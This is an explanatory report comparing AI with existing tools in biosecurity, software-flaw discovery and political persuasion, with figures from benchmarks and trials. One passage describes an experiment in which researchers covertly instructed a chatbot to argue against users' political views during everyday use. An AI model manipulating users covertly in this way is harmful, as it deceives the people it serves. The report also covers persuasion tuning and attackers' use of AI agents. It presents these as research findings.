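In September 2025, RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published the Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools to help governments decide which tools to examine first. The two organizations identified 1,107 tools from 76 countries, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026). Developers released almost as many of these tools in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years.

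The researchers selected 57 of the most advanced tools for a closer look. In *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, a RAND Europe talk that puts the total slightly higher, at 1,131, Zakaria (2026) explains that they gave each tool a single score combining how far its capabilities would help with misuse and how mature and available it was.

RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rates 13 of the 57 tools (23%) "Red", the level of highest concern, and 15 (26%) "Amber", which calls for case-by-case follow-up. The other 29 needed no immediate action. The tools were chosen for being advanced, so the 23% figure doesn't apply to biological tools in general.

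Eight of the 13 tools of most concern (61.5%) were fully open source. Anyone can download such a tool, and its developer can't take it back. But availability counts toward a tool's Red rating, so the 61.5% doesn't show that developers are especially likely to release dangerous tools. Chan and colleagues also found no correlation in the index between a tool's misuse-relevant capabilities and its accessibility, which is more informative. Developers were apparently not holding back the more worrying tools, although a weak tendency would be hard to detect among only 57. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a separate survey of 375 biological tools, in which only 3%, or about 11, had any safeguards.

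A Red rating is a reason to examine a tool more closely. It doesn't measure uplift, because the index did not compare what people achieve with and without the tool.

### More people, or more powerful tools

Many biosecurity researchers worry about language models and biological design tools for different reasons. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023) made this distinction early. Language models explain existing knowledge and help with laboratory problems, so they mainly increase the number of people who can do what experts already can. Design tools mainly increase what skilled people can do, which Sandbrink calls raising the ceiling. Together, the two could let more people reach that higher ceiling.

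Others have adopted the distinction. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* points out that some tools could advance the scientific frontier instead of lowering skill barriers, so rules written for chatbots may not cover them. Some of those rules apply only to models trained with very large amounts of computing power, which is a good guide to what a chatbot can do but may be a poor guide for biological tools. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) records similar views from a June 2025 meeting of more than 50 experts and calls the two concerns diffusion and amplification.

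This division is a useful first approximation, but Sandbrink already expected it to blur. Design tools could also lower barriers if their designs worked without laboratory testing, and language models trained further on biological data might become the best design tools. General models have since begun to do design work. Chan and colleagues report that Claude autonomously designed new proteins, which passed laboratory tests. If an agent does this by running specialized software, much of the ability comes from the software, as it does when an agent runs ARIMA, though the user still gets the design.

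Language models can also help people who are already skilled. According to Chan and colleagues, experts are likely to gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting rather than basic competence. A government program might therefore see a small relative gain, but that gain could matter more than a large one for a lone beginner because the program also has laboratories, specialist staff and its own data.

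The claim that specialized tools extend what skilled people can achieve also has to be tested against a baseline, which is what those people could do with older methods. A new, specialized tool isn't necessarily better than those methods, since models that predict gene activity have often failed to beat a simple formula.

### Choosing a tool and running it

Lee and colleagues tested how well agents could do the expert's part of the work, using seven models from early 2026. Four of them (Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3) are available only through their developers. The other three (DeepSeek v4 Pro, GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6) have weights that anyone can download.

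The first part tested whether an agent could choose a suitable tool, with web search available. In 32 questions, Lee and colleagues described only a function, such as generating protein structures. In another 29, they described a realistic project with a particular goal. The agents answered every question in two formats, with and without a list of 53 tools to choose from, and repeated each three times.

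On the plain questions, six of the seven models scored above 80% with the list, and all seven did slightly worse without it. Random guessing would be right about 2% of the time on questions with one right answer, and somewhat more often on those with several. The models therefore contain a lot of information about which tool does what. With only 32 questions, though, a score of 80% has a standard error of up to seven points, so the test can't rank models whose scores are close.

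All seven models did worse on the realistic projects than on the plain questions. Refusals explain part of the drop, but models that answered nearly everything also scored noticeably lower. Lee and colleagues caution against concluding that models know the tools but struggle to apply that knowledge, because the realistic questions were different questions, not the plain ones with details added, and may simply have been harder.

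In the second part, the agents had to operate two tools that the Global Risk Index had rated a high priority. The tasks were basic computer demonstrations with no laboratory work, and nobody checked whether the resulting designs would work. Agents that attempted the tasks often completed them, but most did not succeed every time. Many failures came from a single mistake, such as mishandling a data file.

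Small errors like these add up in longer projects. If an agent gets each step right 90% of the time and never notices its mistakes, it will get five steps in a row right only about 59% of the time (0.9⁵). Lee and colleagues think that even a person who didn't know the tool could have prevented many of the failures by checking the agent's work and asking questions, but they did not test this. If they are right, the results for agents working alone underestimate what a person and an agent could do together. In the desk-based study of novices, however, models often did better alone than with a person, so adding a person may not improve the results.

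Giving the agents more biological information did not reliably help. This makes sense if many of the failures were computing errors, such as mishandled data, which extra biology would not fix. The result also suggests that a biology expert would find it hard to predict what an agent needs to be told.

### What refusals do to a score

Refusals were common, especially among the four models available only through their developers. Lee and colleagues also counted a block by a separate filter as a refusal, and treated every refusal as a failed attempt. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often on one of the operating tasks that the test could not establish how capable they were.

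A low score can therefore mean either that a model lacks an ability or that its developer has restricted the model. Counting refusals as failures is right for measuring what the public can get from the model as sold, but wrong for estimating what would happen if the safeguards failed, because a model that refuses everything scores zero however capable it is.

The same problem affects *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that tests whether agents can use AI tools for protein design. Seven of the 15 models refused every task. Scores varied substantially among the other eight, and Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Pro scored highest, but some of the models that refused may be more capable. Cai and colleagues conclude that language models can substantially lower the barriers to protein design, but are inconsistent at planning, devising a strategy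 and combining biological knowledge with tool use.

Human experts also did some of the tasks in ABLE. RAND tested only agents, so its results can't show how 80% compares with a biologist's score. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks*, which describes another benchmark, compares agents with biologists who have PhDs and some coding experience. The agents matched or beat the biologists on well-documented technical procedures, but had mixed results on work that called for biological creativity and could not automate the whole process.

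An expert baseline shows whether an agent can replace an expert at a task, but not how much uplift it provides. Lee and colleagues describe their realistic questions as measuring the marginal uplift that agents may provide in choosing tools, but no one answered the questions without an agent, so they measure only the agents' ability. A biology student with a search engine might have found many of the right tools or very few.

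### Substitutes and complements

A language model and a specialized tool can each make the other less useful or more useful. They are substitutes if together they add less than the sum of what each adds alone, and complements if together they add more. The invented figures for forged documents contain one case of each. This table shows how many extra frauds per 1,000 attempts succeed, compared with forgers who have neither the program nor the model:

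| | Trained forgers | Untrained people |
|---|---|---|
| Added by the program alone | 40 | 5 |
| Added by the model alone | 20 | 20 |
| Sum of the two | 60 | 25 |
| Added by both together | 50 | 100 |

The program and the model are partial substitutes for trained forgers, whose gain from using both is 10 less than the sum of their gains from using each alone. For untrained people, the two are strong complements, because the joint gain is four times the sum of the separate gains.

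Suppose one evaluator tests the program on untrained people and finds 5 extra successes, while another tests the model and finds 20. Both results are correct and look modest. Adding them gives 25 extra successes, but this misses another 75 that occur only when the same person has both the program and the model.

A Frontier Model Forum brief warns that combining agents with biological tools may create capabilities that are "not readily apparent when either is evaluated in isolation". Even an agent that doesn't advance biology can reduce the expertise needed to use an existing tool. The brief therefore recommends evaluating agents and tools together.

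The Forum's members are leading AI developers, and its brief draws on conversations with experts and existing studies, including RAND's. The brief explains why the combination might matter but doesn't measure how much. Others have reached similar conclusions. The experts convened by the Federation of American Scientists wanted evaluators to look at whole systems, since users can connect several tools and switch between models. NTI (2026), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, reports that agents that write and run code have opened computational biology to "a much wider group of researchers". Most of those researchers presumably have good intentions, and they benefit from the same combination.

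As with forgery, a general model may add little for people who can already run a biological tool and much for those who can't, but published studies haven't yet measured the size of either effect. The benchmarks tested agents with tools, and ABLE also included experts, but none of these studies compared novices using a tool alone with novices using a tool and an agent. Even an agent that runs a tool perfectly is limited by what the tool can do, and a design made on a computer still has to work in a laboratory.

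### The case for doubt, and what came after it

In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (December 2024) argued that the evidence of danger from either kind of system was thin. Peppin worked at the research arm of Cohere, an AI developer. Kapoor and Bommasani, who had proposed the six-step framework for marginal risk earlier that year, co-wrote the paper.

An early exercise in which students reportedly gained dangerous knowledge from language models did not compare the models with the internet. When researchers added that comparison, the effect mostly disappeared. Neither RAND's planning exercise nor an OpenAI test with 50 biology PhDs and 50 undergraduates found statistically significant uplift. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from its Claude 3 model, but did not fully report its methods or statistics.

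Peppin and colleagues knew of no case in which anyone had misused a biological tool to cause real harm. The tools still made errors on core tasks, and the data needed to improve them were scarce and expensive. Using them well also took skill, materials and staff, which suggested that the risk came mainly from governments and other sophisticated groups. Peppin and colleagues did not dismiss future risks, and they asked for studies that cover every stage from idea to harm and report how much a system adds to existing tools, including the internet.

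Part of this argument has weakened since 2024. If agents can choose and run biological tools, the need for skilled users is less of a safeguard than it was, at least for work done on a computer. The studies by Lee, Cai and their colleagues are direct evidence of that, and Zhang and colleagues found large gains for novices on computer-based tasks. The need for materials, equipment and practical skill remains. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, novices with language models were no more likely to complete the core tasks than novices without them, though the trial could have missed a moderate benefit.

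Chan and colleagues reviewed the evidence in September 2026 and concluded that uplift exists but mainly affects digital tasks. They found no published study in which AI had designed a new human pathogen that researchers then validated in the laboratory. Steph Guerra of RAND, who co-wrote the agent assessment, told Axios in August 2026 that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed", but stressed that the capabilities were advancing fast (*A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*).

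*How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) reports that Anthropic recently disclosed five cases in which users asked Claude for help with enhancing pathogens or toxins. These cases provide some evidence about intent because they show that some people try, which tests with volunteers can't show. They don't show whether the users could have carried out their plans, or how much more Claude would have helped them than the software they could already download.

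Peppin and colleagues asked for better baselines. Several studies now compare language models with the internet, but the comparison with existing biological tools is still missing. The evidence also goes out of date quickly. One participant at the 2025 meeting noted that the research then shaping policy had come out in 2024 and tested models built in 2022. RAND published results in June 2026 on models released between February and April, but newer models have already replaced several of those it tested.

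## Finding software flaws: AI agents and the tools that came before

Studies of what chatbots add in biology have mostly not compared them with existing software. Cybersecurity is a better place to look for that comparison, because tools that search software for flaws are widely used and much older than language models. Public databases also record which flaws people find and which ones attackers use, so there is some evidence about outcomes as well as test scores.

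A security flaw, or vulnerability, is a mistake in a program that lets someone make the program do something it shouldn't, such as reveal private data. An exploit is a working method for taking advantage of a flaw. Finding flaws and building exploits are separate skills, and a model can be much better at one than the other.

### Fuzzers and static analyzers

A fuzzer runs a program over and over with varied inputs, many of them nonsense, and records the ones that make it crash or misbehave. A crash is good evidence of a real mistake, so fuzzers raise few false alarms. But they can only find flaws in the parts of a program that their inputs reach.

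A static analyzer inspects code without running it and flags patterns that often cause trouble. It can cover every line, including lines that rarely run. However, it has to estimate what the program would do, so it also warns about a lot of harmless code.

Static analyzers date from the 1970s and fuzzers from the late 1980s. In 2016, DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, held a contest in which machines found and fixed flaws without human help, years before language models could do the same.

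Attackers have always had these tools too, but the tools have mainly helped defenders. A software company can run them on its own code before release, and a single fix protects everyone who installs it. Kapoor and other supporters of measuring marginal risk cite this history as a reason not to assume that a model that finds flaws will help attackers more than defenders.

The history is less reassuring if AI finds flaws faster than people can repair them. An agent might also run the older tools for someone who lacks the skill to use them, as agents already do with some biology software.

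### AI and older tools on the same programs

In November 2024, Google's Big Sleep team reported that its AI agent had found an unknown flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program. The team then ran a fuzzer on SQLite for 150 processor-hours without finding the flaw. The team had helped the agent by showing it a recent change to the code and asking it to look for related mistakes. The comparison also covers only one flaw, which the team chose because the agent had found it. A fair test would also count the flaws that a fuzzer finds and the agent misses.

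DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, was much larger. Seven teams built systems that had to find and repair flaws in open-source programs without human help. The systems found 54 flaws that the organizers had planted and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws. In some tasks a system had to search a whole program, while in others it received a recent change to the code, which narrowed the search.

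The leading systems combined language models with fuzzers and static analyzers, so the contest is good evidence that the combination works. But the ranking compared these systems with one another, so it doesn't show how many flaws the older tools would have found alone. The teams could have measured that by rerunning their systems without the language models, as Tan and colleagues did with forecasting.

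A test on curl, a program for transferring data, comes closer to measuring what a new model adds. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes curl as one of the most heavily audited programs in the world. Its maintainers had reportedly used several AI code scanners before they tried Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026 and gave only to selected organizations. Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw "no evidence" that Mythos was better at finding problems than the earlier tools.

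This result shows how much Mythos added after the other tools had been used, which is what curl's maintainers need to know. To find out which tool is best, someone would have to run them all on the same unrepaired version, because the earlier tools had already found the easier flaws.

Few programs have been scrutinized as much as curl, so Mythos may add more when used on other software. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, judged Mythos to be as good as elite security researchers. Mythos also found a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD and a 16-year-old one in the video software FFmpeg. Everything people had tried before had missed these flaws, so Mythos did add something to the older tools as people had used them.

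The older tools might also have found more with a bigger budget. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits to organizations that used Mythos to secure their software. Among 21 notable organizations, the number of recorded serious flaws was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Epoch AI cautions that higher spending may explain part of this rise and that earlier models might have found many of the same flaws.

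### Do smaller models find the Mythos flaws?

Fort, in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, tested small, inexpensive models on two of the flaws that Anthropic had publicized. Fort works at AISLE, a company that sells its own AI system for finding flaws. Semgrep, a company that makes a static analyzer, ran a similar test with five models, some of them large, and described it in *Needles and haystacks* (2026). The amount of help varied a lot:

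| Test | What the models received | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's original search with Mythos | Whole codebases, and tools for running and checking programs | Found both flaws |
| Semgrep, whole file | The file containing the flaw | Main finding named the right function in 3 of 80 attempts |
| Semgrep, single function | Only the flawed function | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 at least partly right in all 32 attempts; other models less reliable |
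| Fort | The flawed function and some context | Eight of eight models found the FreeBSD flaw; one of eight fully explained the OpenBSD flaw |

A function is a short, named block of code, and FreeBSD is another operating system. Only Mythos had to search without being told where to look. Even being pointed to a single file is a substantial hint, since a large codebase can contain hundreds of thousands of files. The other models could also only read the code, while Mythos could run programs to test its guesses and used a conventional error detector to confirm them, so part of its advantage may come from those tools.

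Fort's eight out of eight is less impressive than it looks. After a reader reported that one small model also saw a flaw in the repaired FreeBSD code, Fort had six models examine both versions three times each:

| Model | Reported a flaw in the flawed version | Reported a flaw in the repaired version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Five other models combined | 15 of 15 | 12 of 15 |

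A predictor that labels all code flawed would also score 18 out of 18 on the flawed version. Only GPT-OSS-120b reliably distinguished the two versions, and the test covered just one function with few repetitions. A maintainer who ran the other models across a whole codebase would get far more false alarms than real flaws.

Many skeptics cited Fort's test as evidence that Anthropic had exaggerated. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* objects that the small models were given hints about where to look and what kind of mistake to find. Fort's article already acknowledges that the experiments don't show small models finding these flaws by themselves. In a reply to the paper, Fort calls them "toy experiments" and points instead to AISLE's full system, which has found more than 180 externally confirmed flaws in over 30 projects. This is much better evidence that finding serious flaws doesn't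 require Mythos. But the system uses a range of models, including some of Anthropic's, so its record doesn't show what small models can do.

Older tools could supply some of the help that the small models received. Semgrep, which has a commercial interest in the conclusion, reports that language models do better when conventional software first selects suspicious code for them than when they get a whole file. The idea is plausible, but in Semgrep's published test the experimenters already knew which function contained the flaw. A real filter would also pass along many harmless functions, and Fort's results suggest that most of the small models would flag those as flawed too.

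### Six to seven months behind

On October 16, 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated that the strongest model with downloadable weights, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks.

The UK's AI Security Institute had found a similar gap in July. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put two slightly older open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

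These are peer comparisons, and they are important. If a company restricts a dangerous model, the gap suggests how much time defenders have to repair their software before anyone can download something similar.

The six-month gap between the two models does not show how much either adds to existing tools. The gap could be the same whether fuzzers already find 10% or 90% of the flaws in a typical program.

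Epoch AI's index also provides little evidence about how well models find flaws. When introduced in June, the index combined about fifteen benchmarks that mostly test whether a model can build exploits, often after reading a description of the flaw. On it, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos was a large advance in building exploits, but was unsure how much better it was at finding flaws on a fixed budget.

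Individual tests can rank models differently. In Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 beat leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI on CyberGym but trailed them on ExploitBench, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Epoch AI suspects the best models are already near CyberGym's maximum possible score, which would make a lead there less informative.

### From capability to risk

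*LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) argues that even a perfect measure of a model's hacking skill would not show how much harm the model is likely to cause. The paper uses the standard parts of a risk assessment: what could go wrong, how often it would happen and how bad it would be. Benchmarks cover the first part and some of the second. Benchmarks don't show whether criminals would use the model, which depends on whether it saves them money, lets them attack more people, takes little skill to use or helps them avoid defenses.

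Scam emails show why this matters. The FBI's complaint center saw no notable increase in phishing reports in 2023, although a surge had seemed likely after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 because language models write scam emails well. Another group's count dropped suddenly that year, which the group attributed to the closure of a service that gave away free web addresses. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing the emails was probably not what limited scammers, though they accept that criminals may have been slow to adopt the models.

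Their case study tested chatbots as assistants to an attacker. They wrote 100 technical questions that such a person might ask, in neutral wording that could equally have come from a system administrator, and ran the set five times on three models:

| Model | Answered the question | Gave a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 93% | 55% |
| GPT-4 | 99% | 52% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 90% | 33% |

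Lukošiūtė and Swanda judged the risk to be moderate, even though these figures show that the chatbots rarely refused and were often right. The chatbots' help sped up familiar work but didn't make new kinds of attack possible, and it was useful mainly to people who already had technical knowledge.

They recommend that evaluators measure what attackers can do without AI and compare models with the tools attackers already use. Their own case study does neither, because no one answered the questions with a search engine or conventional software. "Moderate" is therefore an informed judgment about uplift rather than a measurement.

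That judgment is also out of date. It applied to 2024 models that answered one question at a time, and Lukošiūtė and Swanda warned that more accurate open models or automated attacks could raise the risk considerably. Both have since appeared. Axios reports that in August 2026 researchers at the security company Dream found that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. A single attack doesn't show how much the agents added to conventional tools.

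Lukošiūtė and Swanda also consider the objection that nobody can reliably predict which abilities criminals will adopt, so broad testing may give an early warning that a narrower risk assessment would miss. They reply that researchers have limited time and must set priorities. Broad tests and risk assessments can coexist, as long as nobody presents a test score as an estimate of harm.

### More than 100,000 recorded flaws

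The number of reported flaws offers a partial check on these arguments. Each publicly reported flaw is given a standard number, called a CVE. The security company VulnCheck counted 100,222 CVEs for 2026 by November 13, according to *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026). Another count had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025.

Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the surge in CVEs to people using AI to find software flaws. Anthropic accounted for 442 CVEs by November 9, less than half a percent of the total.

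Fuzzers and static analyzers were also available in 2025, so their existence can't explain why the total doubled. The most likely explanation is that AI helped people find many flaws they had not found with older tools. But according to Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, more organizations can now issue CVE numbers, which raises the count even if nobody finds more flaws. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) likewise cites forecasters who attribute the increase to both AI and changes in reporting. People may also have spent more time and money searching.

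Attackers use only a small share of these flaws. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) calculates this share by dividing the number of flaws newly known to be exploited in a period by the number recorded in the same period. The share peaked at 2.7% in late 2023 and had fallen to about 1.4% by the first half of 2026.

In the first half of 2026, the share of recorded flaws that were exploited fell even though the number of newly exploited flaws rose by 10% from the previous six months. The share fell because the number of recorded flaws rose faster, by 45%. Zero Day Clock does not divide one count by the other because the new numbering rules inflate only the recorded total.

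Attackers often start using a flaw months or years after it becomes public, so the newest flaws have had little time to be counted as exploited. Garrity partly avoids this problem by counting only flaws exploited within 31 days of publication. There were about 200 in the first half of 2026, in line with 196 in 2024 and 194 in 2025. By this measure, the surge in recorded flaws had not yet led to a similar rise in early attacks.

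Google's figures are more worrying. In *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double*, Greig (2026) reports that Google's researchers counted 141 flaws that were both disclosed and exploited in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, an increase of about two thirds in the monthly rate. The researchers also think attackers are getting better at using AI to exploit flaws whose fixes many users have not yet installed. Garrity found that the typical delay between a flaw's publication and evidence of its exploitation had fallen from 120 days to 80.

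Attackers do not seem to exploit flaws found with AI more often than other flaws. Of the 1,061 flaws that Garrity could attribute to AI-assisted searches, attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%. With so few cases, the 95% interval runs from about 0.8% to 2.2%, which easily includes the overall rate. Garrity concludes that the impact of AI has so far been "real but modest".

That conclusion fits what researchers have disclosed, but disclosed flaws mostly show how AI helps defenders. An attacker who finds a flaw with AI has reason to keep it secret, so the records won't include it until someone else finds it. The records also don't show whether an attacker used AI, a fuzzer or both, or how much damage the attack did. To measure what AI adds for attackers, researchers would need a trial like the ones in biology, with a control group that can use fuzzers and static analyzers.

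## Political persuasion: chatbots against canvassers, debaters and small trained models

Researchers have run several trials comparing AI with capable alternatives at persuasion, though such trials are scarce in cybersecurity. The persuasion trials test whether chatbots can sway voters or raise money better than the people and advertisements that already do so.

### Measuring a change of mind

In a typical experiment, people rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after talking with a chatbot. A control group gets no argument about that policy:

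> persuasive effect = average agreement after the argument − average agreement in the control group

Some experiments measure behavior instead, such as how much of a small payment people give to charity.

A less reliable method is to ask people how persuasive a message seems. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) criticize OpenAI for relying mainly on such ratings when it classed o1 as a "medium" persuasion risk. Earlier research had found that these ratings rarely match changes in opinion.

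A control group that hears no argument is a weak baseline for estimating misuse, because almost any competent argument is more persuasive than none. Suppose a chatbot raises average agreement from 50 to 58. If a campaign's leaflets already raise it to 56, the chatbot gives that campaign two extra points, not eight.

Chen, Kalla and colleagues compared chatbots with real campaign advertisements in two experiments with 10,417 people and found them about equally persuasive. That result did not hold for the newer models tested in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026). The paper measured support for letting immigrants without legal status pay the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. An ad raised the share of supporters by 13.5 percentage points, and the four chatbots raised it by an average of 20.3.

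People also spent more time with the chatbots than with the ad. The ad lasted 30 to 60 seconds, while the median conversation took seven turns and contained about 600 words from the chatbot. The experiment tested only people who had agreed to a conversation, and a campaign would first have to get that agreement.

### Against debaters and canvassers

An ad can't answer questions, so a skilled person is a closer rival to a chatbot. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants discussed British policy questions by text with either a person or a leading language model, such as Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4. They were not told which. This table gives the results in points on the 100-point agreement scale:

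| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The lead over the coached debaters comes from their own experiment, and the other leads from an analysis that pools all three.

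The debaters are a much stronger baseline than the ordinary online workers, who may have lacked skill or had little reason to try. All the debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, had three weeks' notice, and were paid for about eight hours of research, and the best could win £1,000. The AI's lead over them is about half its lead over the online workers, but it is far better evidence of unusual persuasive ability.

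Speed seems to explain most of the lead. The AI replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The limits also cut the number of checkable factual claims it made per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Whether the claims were true seemed to matter little, and participants were largely unable to tell which were.

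Coaching helped much less. The debaters spent eight hours with a tool that let them practice against the AI and see what it would have written at any stage of their earlier conversations, but they gained only one point, which could have been luck.

The importance of speed also reveals a weakness in the human baseline, which used skilled debaters but limited their tools. To keep out AI-written text, the experiments disabled copying and pasting, and human persuaders could not type while waiting for a reply. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that these rules may have slowed people down. They did not test debaters who could paste from a library of prepared answers, which a real campaign could give its staff.

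The fourth experiment measured donations. Participants talked with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers from a British firm, then chose how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. The firm had raised £824,297 for that charity between 2016 and 2023, so its canvassers were a strong baseline. The canvassers increased average donations by 6.6 pence over the control group, and the AI increased them by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. The ratio is imprecise because the 95% interval for the canvassers' effect runs from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The difference of 14.7 pence is more certain, with an interval from 11.3 to 18.1 pence.

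These were small gifts of money that the participants had just received from the researchers. The canvassers also had to type, whereas they usually talk to people, and they might do better face to face.

The effects mostly faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants from the first three experiments five to ten months later, the AI's effect among those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

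### Training a small model to persuade

Anyone can download a small language model and modify it without the monitoring a company can apply to its own chatbot. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied how persuasive such a model could become in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Their three experiments involved 76,977 people in the UK, 19 language models and 707 political issues.

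Larger models were more persuasive, but only by about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size but trained differently in the final stages, differed by 3.5 points. Telling a model to use facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for telling it only to be as persuasive as possible. But in Chen, Kalla and Le's experiments, telling GPT-4.1 to use facts and evidence reduced its effect.

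Hackenburg and colleagues tried two ways of making Llama 3.1 8B, a small downloadable model, more persuasive. They trained it further on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier experiment, which brought no significant gain. They also had it write at least 12 possible replies at each turn and used a second model, called a reward model, to pick the one it predicted would change the person's opinion most. They had trained the reward model on 56,283 earlier conversations.

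The reward model raised Llama's effect from about 6 points to 9. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which took roughly 50 times as much computing power to train, had an effect of 8.6 points. In a statement published by the University of Oxford (2025), Hackenburg said further training can make tiny, publicly available models as persuasive as huge commercial ones.

That statement goes somewhat beyond the result. The reward model was a modified version of GPT-4o, so the complete system was not small, and further training of the small model alone had not helped significantly. The experiment shows that a small model can write replies as persuasive as a large model's if a large model selects the best ones, but not that someone with only a laptop could do the same. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was also clearly ahead, at 11.8 points.

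A risk estimate that covers only the largest models would miss a modified small model that persuades about as well as a recent large one. It would also overstate how much each new large model adds. The March 2025 GPT-4o added 11.8 points compared with no argument, but only about three compared with the modified Llama. A comparison with other companies' models would also miss modified models if it covered only the models as released.

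Model size matters even less for single written messages. In *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024), messages from the largest of 24 models were barely more persuasive than those from models a tenth of the size or smaller.

### Messages tailored to the reader

Another common fear is that AI will use personal data to write a different message for each voter. The right baseline for a tailored message is a good message sent to everyone.

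Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, made this comparison with 8,587 Americans. GPT-4 wrote each person an argument of about 200 words on one of four issues. For some people it used between one and nine facts about them, such as age, religion and party. Others received an argument written without personal data, or one tailored to the wrong facts:

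| Message | Average effect |
|---|---|
| Tailored to the reader | 4.8 points |
| Not tailored | 6.2 points |
| Tailored to the wrong facts | 3.1 points |

Tailoring had no measurable benefit. The gap between the first two rows could easily be due to chance, and using more facts made no clear difference. On sanctions against China, the untailored message did significantly better than the tailored one, by 11.9 points to 7.3. If Hackenburg and Margetts had compared the tailored messages only with no message, the 4.8-point effect would have looked like evidence that tailoring works.

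The paper calls the untailored text the "best message", but GPT-4 had written it without personal data, and nobody had tested it against alternatives. A study with a stronger baseline found the opposite. According to MIT News' *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*, Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues first tested many video ads on more than 23,000 people, then compared the best performer with ads matched to each viewer. Matching on one trait, such as party, could be 70% more effective than the best single ad, but matching on more traits added nothing, and the benefit varied a lot by issue.

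The difference is probably because Tappin and colleagues had data on which viewers responded to which ads, whereas GPT-4 had to guess what would appeal to each reader. In the 2025 experiments, which tested conversations on 707 issues, personal data added only 0.4 points on average. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts also stress that their result does not show that tailoring with AI can't work.

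### Eight weeks of hidden arguments

In all these experiments, the researchers made sure that participants received the argument. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built their own chatbot service and paid 3,160 registered voters in three US states to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they secretly instructed the chatbot to argue against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when the subject fitted naturally into a conversation.

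The other users had an ordinary chatbot. At the end of the eight weeks, some of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view. Velez and colleagues treated support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a vote in an imaginary referendum:

| Method | Change in the vote | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of hidden arguments | 1 percentage point | –1.6 to 3.7 |
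| One open conversation | 21 percentage points | 16.9 to 24.9 |

These figures count people who changed sides, so they can't be compared directly with points on the 100-point agreement scale.

To be persuaded, someone must receive a message and then accept it, and the hidden arguments did poorly at both. After five weeks, only a third of targeted users had encountered the subject. Velez and colleagues then added news stories and suggested topics about the economy, but 40% of the targeted users still never encountered it.

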